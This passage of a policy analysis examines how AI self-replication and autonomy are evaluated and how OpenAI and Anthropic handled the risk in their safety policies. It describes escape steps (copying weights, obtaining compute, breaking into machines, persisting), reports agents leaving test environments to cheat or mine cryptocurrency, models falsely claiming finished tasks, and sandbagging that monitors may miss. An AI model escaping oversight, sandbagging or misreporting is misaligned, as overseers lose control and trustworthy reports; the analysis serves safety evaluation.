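Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified to a Senate subcommittee the week after the announcement. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that his research over the previous decade had focused on "the problem of control", or how people could keep power over systems that would eventually become more powerful than they are. He was introducing his own work and wasn't criticising the commitments, but someone who shares his concern could fairly object that the White House reduced the central problem to one line of a list and didn't explain why it included that line.

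This objection matters in practice because a company that reads all of commitment one as a promise about misuse will probably hire experts on weapons and hacking, test the version of the model customers will use, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. A company worried about loss of control would also want to know what the model does on the company's own servers during long tasks set by its staff. It would have to limit which computers the model can reach and record what the model does on them. The White House asked companies to store the weights securely, but it didn't ask them to monitor the model.

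A defender of the text could reply that testing capacity is useful against both dangers. If a model can't set up a working copy of itself even when testers instruct and help it, then neither a criminal using the model nor the model acting unprompted is likely to succeed. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended this approach two months earlier, partly because they expected a model's inclinations to be harder to test. On this view, the item is brief because it doesn't need to specify who or what would start the replication.

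The reply works as long as models fail the test. Once a model passes, the company needs to know whether the danger comes from its customers or from the model, because closing a customer's account only helps if the customer is the danger. The commitments give no guidance for that situation. This is a substantial weakness, but it doesn't show that concern about misuse displaced an earlier plan to deal with loss of control. No earlier draft is public, and the drafters might have written even less about self-replication if they had only considered misuse.

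Officials also had good reasons to begin with national security. The government was familiar with biological and cyber threats long before language models existed. Michael Depp of CNAS pointed out that the risks in the fact sheet were existing problems "that AI is being added to", so testers could draw on earlier work. A biologist who has spent years assessing dangerous pathogens can judge a chatbot's advice about them, but there was no comparable body of experts on self-replicating language models.

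The evidence for chemical and biological risks was also stronger. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, cited researchers who had repurposed a drug-discovery AI tool to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. Others had connected GPT-4 to a system that could plan and carry out scientific experiments, some of which involved synthesising chemical weapons. Ee and O'Brien reported that two senators had proposed a bipartisan bill to examine whether advanced AI could help people develop bioweapons.

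Much of the administration's earlier contact with the companies had been about cybersecurity. Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April 2023 to discuss it, according to FedScoop. Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Officials with these concerns would naturally write a commitment on model weights that focused on spies and disloyal staff.

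These reasons explain why biological and cyber threats came first. They are a weaker explanation for why the White House didn't add a sentence on what a self-replicating model might do, since that would have taken nothing away from the other subjects. Most likely, officials had no incident to describe. Bill Drexel of CNAS, writing about international agreements on AI, observed that governments have often needed near misses to find the political will to restrain a dangerous technology. In July 2023, officials could cite a long history of Chinese industrial espionage, but no known case of a model copying itself out of a company's control.

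## How self-replication and autonomy are tested, and what the tests have found

Most tests of self-replication follow ARC's work on GPT-4 and give a model each task separately, such as renting a server or starting a copy of itself. This makes testing safer and helps evaluators find where a model gets stuck. But a model that can do every task separately may still be unable to do them all in a row.

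### The parts of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, set out a detailed division in 2025. According to AISI's *RepliBench*, a model needs four abilities to spread across the internet by itself:

- Obtaining weights: it has to copy its weights out of the place where the developer keeps them.
- Obtaining resources: it needs money or computing power for new copies.
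- Replicating onto compute: it has to get a copy working on a new machine.
- Persistence: it has to keep its access to that machine and avoid coming back under human control.

AISI made this list by working backwards, adapting a method that safety engineers use to trace the possible causes of a failure. It asked what a model would need in order to replicate, then what each of those things would require, until it reached jobs small enough to test. This produced 20 evaluations, made up of 65 tasks according to one part of AISI's summary and 86 according to another.

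In one task, the model has to open an account with a cloud provider and pass simulated email and text message checks. In another, it has to pass a simple identity check, like those banks use, with a fake photograph and ID card. In the most direct test of replication, the model has to put copies of itself on a network of machines, and AISI then checks whether a copy can do the same.

AISI ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed environment, and used imitations of outside services where it could. In 2023, METR had let its agents use real websites, with a person reviewing many of the actions that could affect the outside world. Imitations are safer and easier to reuse, but agents may get past them more easily, since a real cloud provider might notice an odd registration and freeze the account.

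Evaluators disagree about whether self-replication tests should require a model to steal its own weights. In METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues left theft out of their definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) because they wanted to know how dangerous a model would be if its weights had already leaked. Their definition omits what may be the hardest step for a model on a company's guarded servers. The omission makes no difference for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights.

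Tests of autonomy are broader, and many don't involve copying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes results on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The best models succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. These results are only indirect evidence about self-replication. A model could be able to write software but unable to rent a server, so a company that reports only this kind of test hasn't tested for self-replication.

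### Ability and inclination

Evaluators normally tell the model to do the task, so they learn whether it can replicate but little about whether it would choose to. In tests by Kinniment and colleagues, when a model declined a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as an agreement and let the model continue. In one attempt at a phishing task, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the model's actions. Overriding refusals is a sensible way to measure ability, since a criminal with a stolen model could train it to stop refusing.

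There is less evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate themselves. In its summary of RepliBench, AISI cited laboratory experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control to reach a goal. It suggested that models' capabilities, rather than their motives, might be the main barrier to escape. In the trends report, however, AISI found no evidence that models had tried to self-replicate spontaneously. Both findings can be true because a model may try to escape when an experiment gives it a reason but never in ordinary use.

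A model might also take steps towards replication for some unrelated purpose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mainly to cheat on a test, according to METR. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an earlier case, in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Both cases suggest that evaluators who look only for a drive to survive or spread could miss a model that would copy itself just to finish a job, though neither case is evidence of self-replication.

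### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three using versions of GPT-4 and one using Claude. Each agent combined its language model with a scaffold, the kind of program that had run GPT-4's code in ARC's earlier test. Each attempted 12 tasks, which the researchers meant to be easier than ARA, so that an agent capable of ARA would probably complete most or all of them.

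The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts. All four agents found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call through an online service, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open-source language model on a rented server and carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part.

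Many of the failures were basic. In the phishing task, one agent researched someone else with the student's name and then built an unconvincing copy of a university login page. Other agents repeated the same failed command or made up the names of employees they were supposed to find. The Claude agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a crash, but it issued a command that would have shut the program down if the real one had been running on that machine.

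The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but they warned that the tests couldn't rule it out for agents in the near future. They thought further training could make even the existing models much more competent. They wanted developers to test the next generation of models, which they imagined having perhaps 100 times as much effective computing power behind them, during training as well as afterwards. The study is also small. Each agent attempted each task only once, so an agent that failed a task might never complete it or might complete it a third of the time.

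In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced its own self-proliferation tasks, which also tested separate skills. AISI later said that evaluations before RepliBench had covered only some aspects of replication, such as copying weights between machines or deploying a basic successor.

### RepliBench and the trend to 2025

AISI tested seven leading models on RepliBench and found that none could do every part of self-replication. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which count a task as a success if the model completes it at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous measure of reliability, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time, if the attempts are independent.

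Success in at least one of several attempts is a reasonable measure of danger when failed attempts have no consequences. For example, a model that can apply for a hundred cloud accounts needs only one provider to accept it. The success rate for a single attempt is more informative if the first failure alerts a security team.

The models did well where a task had a clear interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a server of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money but failed the identity check completely, often because they drew crude ID cards. AISI expected this check to become easier for models soon, because better image generators had appeared since the test. The models also struggled to get past realistic defences around weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

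The trends report follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over a longer period. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. The best models were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running.

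An average of 60% can hide this unevenness. A model might score 100% on six tasks and close to zero on an essential seventh, and still have a high average. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without instructions.

AISI had more confidence in low scores. It argued that a model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate, at least if replication works as the institute had assumed. That condition matters because a model may be able to get round an obstacle. A model that can't pass a bank's identity check can't easily rent a server, but it might break into someone else's. Evaluators therefore have to ask whether a failed task was a necessary step or only one possible route.

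### Why a failed test is weak evidence

If a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do so under those conditions, but a failure doesn't rule out success with different tools, different instructions or more attempts. Efforts to bring out a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, can include clearer instructions, a better scaffold, more attempts or further training on similar tasks.

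Elicitation can make a large difference to test results. On a standard set of software problems, AISI compared models with only a basic scaffold to the best agents outside developers had built. In late 2024, the developers' scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by AISI's most recent tests, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds now mattered less or the problems had become too easy to reveal a difference.

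Training can also have a similar effect unintentionally. Kinniment and colleagues found that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, after OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and less harmful. They offered this only as a possible example, and the released version's ability to handle longer texts may also have helped. Still, the result supports OpenAI's caution about judging the released model by the early one.

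A model may also fail without properly attempting the task. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing. Others identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have taken these failures as signs of inability.

The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found none, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor looked for written reasoning about underperforming, so it could have missed models that sandbagged without writing such reasoning down.

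A negative result is much stronger when evaluators have tried hard to overturn it. For example, they might remove the model's refusals, train it on similar tasks, allow many attempts and read the records to find out why it still failed. If a company reports only that its model "did not demonstrate" self-replication, readers can't tell whether anyone took steps like these.

### From separate steps to a whole chain

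Suppose self-replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, regardless of how it did on the others. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so a model that scores well on every step would still fail at the whole task about two times out of three.

Retries raise this figure quickly. If the model gets two tries at each step, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Its chance of passing each step is then 96%, and its chance of completing all five is about 82% (0.96⁵).

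An untested step can have the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluators did not test the defences around the model's weights, and the model can get past them only 5% of the time. With one attempt at each step, the chance of completing the longer chain is 0.33 × 0.05, or about 1.6%.

| Tries at each of the five steps | Chance of completing the five steps | Chance with an extra 5% step, tried once |
|---|---|---|
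| One | 33% | 1.6% |
| Two | 82% | 4.1% |
| Three | 96% | 4.8% |

Retrying the five easier steps can't raise the overall chance of success above 5%, so the hard step matters more than the other five combined. But even a 1.6% chance isn't negligible if the model can start over, because 42 independent attempts would give it about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Real steps are rarely independent. A model that fails an identity check because it can't draw a convincing ID card will probably fail again on the second try, so retries may help less than the table suggests. If each of five steps has an 80% success rate, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 0% of the time (if every attempt fails at exactly one step) to 80% (if the same attempts succeed at all five). Evaluators can narrow this range only by testing the whole chain.

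### The Fudan claims and what counts as a copy

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China claimed that two models had replicated themselves, in a paper titled "Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line" that had not been peer-reviewed. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers tested a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion. In ten trials, the models produced separate, working copies 50% and 90% of the time, respectively.

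The researchers used two scenarios. In one, the model had to detect that it was about to be shut down and copy itself first. In the other, it had to make a copy that would go on to make another. The models dealt with some obstacles, including missing files and conflicting programs, without human help.

BGR stressed that the models were following instructions. The researchers had also given them a scaffold with the tools to operate a computer. These points rule out the most alarming reading, in which a model escapes without being told to, but they don't undermine the claim that the models can replicate themselves. The small number of trials is a separate weakness, because a model with a true success rate of 70% would succeed five times or fewer in about 15% of ten-trial experiments.

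It is harder to say whether the models did enough to count as replicating. They already had access to their own weights, and the set-up BGR described did not require them to earn money, break into another computer or get past any defences. The experiment mainly tested replication onto compute, which is one of the four parts into which AISI divides self-replication. It also falls well short of ARA as Kinniment and colleagues defined it. But the self-replication item in the July 2023 commitments mentions only making copies, which the Fudan models did.

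In the later paper *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) define self-replication as copying that also persists and works across different computing environments. They rate models separately for replication and persistence to distinguish a model that makes one fragile copy from one whose copies last. Live Science describes another paper, from September 2025, which argued that the ability to copy itself doesn't alone make an agent dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more.

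The Fudan result is best understood as evidence that openly available models of 2024 could install working copies of themselves when told to and given the tools. The objection that the models had access to their own weights has limited force for such models, since a criminal can download the weights and give them the same access. A stronger objection is that the models didn't have to obtain a computer that belonged to someone else. A model that can't do this can only copy itself onto machines that its operator controls and can switch off.

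### Breaking into other computers

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, tested this missing step in May 2026. Its researchers told models to break into another computer through a flaw in a web application, copy a set of weights and a scaffold onto it, and start a working copy there. Palisade Research reported these success rates:

| Model | Weights it copied | Success rate |
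|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6% to 19% |

The Decoder explained that the Claude and GPT models copied another model's weights because they had no access to their own. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude could break into a weakly defended machine and install a model there, not the chance that it could steal its own weights from Anthropic, which would be much harder. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller one ran on a single high-end graphics processor.

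Live Science reported that the success rate had risen within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. These figures come from the same kind of test, so they are better evidence of progress than a comparison between different studies would be.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Euronews (2026) reported that, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. One run is enough to prove that such a chain is possible, but not to establish how often it would happen. If the model had one try at each of the three jumps, with an independent 33% chance of success each time, it would complete all three in about 4% of runs.

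The researchers described their study as the first to show a model breaking into a target and replicating itself from start to finish. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in the study, thought this was probably true. But he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. The researchers deliberately put security flaws in the test environments, so the study measures what models can do once a way in exists and is much weaker evidence of how often they would find one.

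O'Reilly also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would attract attention. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the most powerful models currently need too much computing power to spread this way. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. These are good reasons to doubt that a leading model could spread unnoticed through well-run companies, but they apply less to small models or unmonitored machines.

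### Small models on household devices

In a study published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic examined whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as TV boxes and smart ovens, which often have poor security. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the researchers divided the process into five steps: find a device, gain the right to run code on it, transfer the weights and supporting software, get the model running, and repeat. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled with the whole sequence.

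One experiment tested whether Android TV boxes could run a model at all. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the researchers bought 15 boxes for about $55 each and split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 500-token reply would take more than 20 minutes.

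Another experiment tested whether models could set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with nine billion parameters did so on eight of nine types of device, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. Its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next, according to Centrum.cz. This is a practical reason to be careful with the assumption that steps are independent, because a replicator whose copies learn from earlier failures could do better on later attempts than its first results suggest.

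The researchers tested the whole chain on a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the study to complete the full test, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. The devices required no login, so breaking in was trivial, and Anthropic called the result an upper bound on real-world success.

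GLM-5.2 may not have copied itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that the model was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. If that is right, the experiment tested whether a large model could spread a smaller one. Whoever controlled the server could have stopped the large model by switching the server off, although the Llama models might have kept running.

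For now, only models too large for the devices can complete the chain. Anthropic predicted that small models would reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. This extrapolation rests on tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments. The company acknowledged that it had not shown a model spreading by itself across real household devices.

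Even a successful replicator of this kind would be slow and fairly weak. Anthropic based its estimate on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them Android TV boxes. It estimated that a fleet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, but with no more combined computing power than about 40 H100 data-centre processors. The greater concern is that no one could switch off such a network from a central point.

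Past experience suggests that defenders could still remove many of the copies. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, was a network of hijacked devices. When internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, they cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who were not notified. But Mirai used attack methods prepared in advance for a limited range of devices, so quarantine might work less well against a model that could adapt to each device it reached.

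## What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI and Anthropic both let ARC test their models for self-replication before they signed the commitments. In autumn 2023 each company covered replication in its safety policy, and Anthropic set a threshold for it, with consequences if a model crossed it. By spring 2025 neither company ranked self-replication among the dangers it watched most closely.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 test

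Three months after the White House announcement, OpenAI (2023) published an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit on its safety work. The company reported that outside testers had examined GPT-4 before its release for four "frontier risks": help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, dangers from tool use, and self-replication. These are four of the five subjects in commitment one, in the same order.

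The self-replication test was the one ARC had run before GPT-4's release, when the commitments didn't yet exist. It is evidence of what OpenAI was already willing to do, so we can't use it to judge whether the commitments changed anything.

In its update, OpenAI reported that ARC had concluded GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to replicate itself, but it gave no figures. It described the experiments as preliminary and the versions tested as early, but left out the system card's warnings that ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and hadn't tested the version customers would use. Someone who read only the update could easily think the conclusion applied to the GPT-4 then on sale.

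OpenAI described its work on other risks more fully than its self-replication test, for which it didn't describe the task or explain what had gone wrong. To find out whether GPT-4 could help someone build a weapon, red-teamers put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened some of the research by several hours. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some security flaws if the program was short enough for the model to take in at once, but that it was bad at writing code to exploit them. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. These accounts also contain few numbers, but they show where the model would help an attacker and where it would fail.

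OpenAI's first major release of a new model after signing was DALL-E 3, an image generator. The company tested whether it could produce diagrams useful for making weapons, which it described as work "within the scope of our voluntary commitments", and found minimal risk. It mentioned no self-replication test, which was sensible for an image generator, although only the September text lets a company skip subjects that aren't relevant to a model. The release therefore gives no evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the self-replication item in commitment one.

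The update also covers the promise to share information. Since July, OpenAI had started a working group within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that developers could confidentially warn one another about dangerous capabilities. The company named self-replication as one of them, along with deception and manipulation. If a developer found that its model could replicate itself, a prompt warning could be valuable to a rival training a similar model. But because the warnings would be confidential, the public could not know whether anyone had sent one.

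### OpenAI's framework

In October 2023, OpenAI was also setting up a team called Preparedness to deal with catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the team's subjects, alongside persuasion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In its update for the UK summit, OpenAI used that term in one passage and "autonomy" in another. The Preparedness Framework it published that December called the category "model autonomy", a broader term that doesn't commit OpenAI to testing whether models can copy themselves.

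The December framework was stricter than the commitments in that OpenAI decided in advance what it would do about a bad result. OpenAI scored models on each danger before and after adding safeguards. According to its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), the company could continue to develop a model only if its score after safeguards was "high" or below. If a research model was extremely capable of acting by itself and no safeguard brought the score down, OpenAI had to stop developing it even if no customer would ever use it, whereas commitment one would have required nothing.

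OpenAI did connect its safety work to the commitments at this stage. *Aleksander Madry statement*, addressed to the US Senate, described OpenAI's efforts as "one more way" of meeting the July 2023 promises. These efforts included a wide range of work, such as reducing bias, publishing system cards and investing in security. The remark is decent evidence that OpenAI saw the commitments as a reason for safety work in general, but much weaker evidence that it thought they required a replication test for each new model.

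In the Paris update, published in February 2025, OpenAI used the phrase "voluntary commitments" for what companies had agreed at the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. This doesn't mean that OpenAI had abandoned the White House commitments, but readers would have had to infer what it had done about the self-replication item from a report on the summit commitments.

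OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, the first change since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised framework concentrates on three "Tracked Categories", which include biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI would also continue to monitor whether AI could improve itself. OpenAI put the risk that a model might seek to replicate itself in a new group of "research" categories, along with the risks that it could hide its abilities, evade safeguards or prevent a shutdown.

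Moving self-replication to a research category looks more like a demotion than the addition Axios described, since the Preparedness team had first treated it as on a par with cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a danger belongs under research while nobody is sure how to measure it. The evidence on self-replication in early 2025 was patchy, and the Fudan experiments had shown how much the result depends on what counts as a copy. But OpenAI warned in the new framework that its systems were becoming "increasingly agentic", or able to act for longer without help. That would have been a better reason to watch autonomy more closely than to stop tracking it as its own category.

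OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may bring self-replication back under the company's rules. It describes how OpenAI intends to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act. Its procedures cover models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model that installed a copy of itself on an outside server would be circumventing oversight. The framework could therefore cover the kind of internal system that commitment one omits, although OpenAI would be acting under a legal duty rather than its 2023 commitment.

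### Anthropic's first threshold

Anthropic gave replication a more definite place in its policy than OpenAI did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, two months after the White House announcement. In it, Anthropic (2023) identified two general sources of catastrophic risk: misuse and "autonomy and replication".

Anthropic also explained why replication was dangerous, which the White House hadn't done. As AI systems improve, they may become able to spread by themselves. Developers can't yet steer such systems reliably, so those that spread might also act against the intentions of the people who designed or used them. Anthropic said this could cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". It was describing loss of control, while the commitments it had just signed were mostly about misuse.

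The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A higher level requires tighter security and more careful release. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability".

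Anthropic defined those early signs as an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks. The tasks covered the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world if no human tried to stop it. Anthropic developed them in consultation with Paul Christiano and ARC's evaluations team, who had tested GPT-4 and Claude that spring.

Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it could pass the test after improvements, such as further training or better tools, that cost less than 1% as much as its original training. The company reasoned that anyone who stole the model could remove its safety training within that budget. The test therefore had to measure what the model could do without its safety training, and a model that refused to do the tasks could still meet the threshold.

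Anthropic also promised to start testing its models long before release, and to repeat the tests every three months and every time the models' effective computing power increased fourfold. Effective computing power is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without any improvement in training methods. The company aimed to set the threshold low enough that a model would reach it before becoming dangerous, with a sixfold margin in computing power.

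The safety margin has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of computing power and triggers the threshold at 10. Anthropic tests it at 9 units and finds nothing. The next test comes at 36 units, after the trigger but before the model becomes dangerous. If Anthropic tested at every eightfold increase in computing power instead of every fourfold increase, the next test would come at 72 units, when the model was already dangerous. The calculation only works if the testers bring out the model's full ability each time, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

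Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model crossed the threshold before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, and to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a model had already gone well past the threshold, senior staff would immediately lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The White House commitments contain no comparable provisions.

Most of the ASL-3 security measures were meant to prevent theft. Anthropic thought a model at that level would be unlikely to keep itself running in the real world or to get past even simple protections around its own weights. The company was more worried that someone might steal the model, and saw a small risk that it could then survive and spread once others had found ways to improve it. Securing the weights helps prevent both theft and escape by the model itself.

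Anthropic also wanted to contain the danger of a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". At ASL-3, it would keep records of internal use for at least 30 days and monitor them for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. These promises would have covered research models like the one involved in the Hugging Face incident of 2026 if its developer had made the same promises and the model had reached ASL-3.

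### What Anthropic disclosed in 2023

In the policy, Anthropic reported that it had worked with ARC to evaluate the autonomous capabilities of "a model similar to Claude 2", and that this model was strictly below ASL-3. Anthropic gave no success rate and didn't explain how the model differed from Claude 2.

The missing number matters because the model could have fallen far below the threshold or just below it. If it had completed 5% of the tasks, another year or two might have passed before a successor reached 50%. A result of 45% would have suggested that Anthropic needed its ASL-3 security almost immediately. Anthropic thought there was "a real risk" that the next generation of models could qualify as ASL-3, though it was referring to misuse as well as replication.

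Anthropic's submission for the UK summit, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, contains even less information. It reports that ARC evaluated the company's systems, and calls ARC a nonprofit that looks for dangerous capabilities such as gathering resources, self-copying and becoming hard to shut down. It describes the ability more clearly than the commitments do, but it doesn't name the models or give a result, whereas OpenAI told the summit that the model ARC tested had failed.

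Anthropic mentioned the White House commitments in both documents but didn't present the replication tests as a way of fulfilling them. It told the summit that it had supported including red-teaming in the July text. In the policy, it wrote that its measures for releasing ASL-2 models, such as model cards, rules for users and ways to report problems, overlapped substantially with the commitments. It also cited its earlier commitments when it promised to guard model weights. The replication threshold didn't come from the White House commitments. Anthropic credited the policy's approach to Christiano and ARC's evaluations team, along with emerging government proposals.

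### The trouble with a 50% score

If a test score defines an ability, a model can gain the ability without changing. Suppose a model completes 30% of Anthropic's tasks, so by the policy's definition it doesn't show early signs of self-replication ability. A month later, testers connect the same model to a better scaffold and it completes 60%, so now it does. It makes more sense to say that the model could do this all along and that the first test failed to reveal it.

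Anthropic could have avoided this problem by describing the score as evidence of the ability. After a low score, testers would then have had to ask whether they had tried hard enough.

The rest of the policy is more careful than the definition. Anthropic told its testers to watch for models that fail only because their safety training makes them refuse. If a model already on the market later turned out to be able to pass, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. The company evidently knew that a model could fail a test despite having the ability being tested, so the objection applies more to the policy's wording than to Anthropic's plans.

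A more practical difficulty is that two models with the same "aggregate" success rate can differ in whether they are able to replicate. Suppose a model has to complete ten tasks to replicate. One model always completes the same five and never the others. Another completes each task half the time. Both have an aggregate success rate of 50%. But if each gets ten independent tries at every task, the second model has about a 99% chance of completing every task at least once, while the first has no chance.

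A threshold of 50% is still a reasonable warning sign. The company has to act at a fixed point, so it can't explain away an awkward result as easily. But the public would have learned much more from a list of the model's results on each task.

### From a threshold to a checkpoint

Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024 with a new version that dropped the replication threshold. In its introduction, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) argues that the company's approach to managing risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

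Anthropic replaced it with a "checkpoint" for autonomous AI capabilities. A model that reached the old threshold would have automatically triggered stricter safety standards. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, according to the company's explanation quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The new threshold in this area covered models that could do AI research and development by themselves.

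The post criticised the change as a downgrade. It argued that self-replication is already worrying, while the ability to do AI research could be catastrophic, so Anthropic had replaced an early trigger with a much more dangerous one. The new trigger would still warn of serious danger, but people would have less time to respond.

Anthropic had some grounds for the change. It had never believed that a model scoring 50% could escape or survive for long, so automatic ASL-3 security may have been too strong a response to that result alone. The post's claim that Anthropic wasn't committing to any particular action was slightly overstated, because further evaluation and faster preparation are both actions. But they're much vaguer than the original rule. An outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had raised a model to ASL-3, but it's difficult to check whether a company has sped up its preparations.

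Another reason to doubt that a threshold for AI research can replace one for replication is that a model can have one ability without the other, though both require it to write code and handle long tasks. In Palisade Research's tests of 2026, a Qwen model small enough to run on one graphics processor copied itself across four computers. Nobody would expect a model of that size to take over the work of a leading AI company's researchers. A developer that waited for its models to automate research before strengthening its precautions might by then have had models capable of spreading for some time.

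By 2025, Anthropic was giving replication still lower priority. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' policies from that year, lists autonomous replication with persuasion and deception among the capabilities for which Anthropic thought it might need a threshold in future. The comparison also describes a cautious rule under which Anthropic treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The rule can't apply to self-replication unless there is a threshold for it.

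OpenAI and Anthropic made similar changes within about six months of each other. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), when METR first compared companies' safety policies in August 2024, it gave autonomous replication as one example of the capabilities for which they set thresholds. Anthropic removed its threshold that October, and OpenAI revised its framework the following April. Neither company had announced that its models were incapable of replication or that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Both seem to have decided that AI systems able to speed up AI research were the more serious danger.

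### Anthropic's rules in 2026

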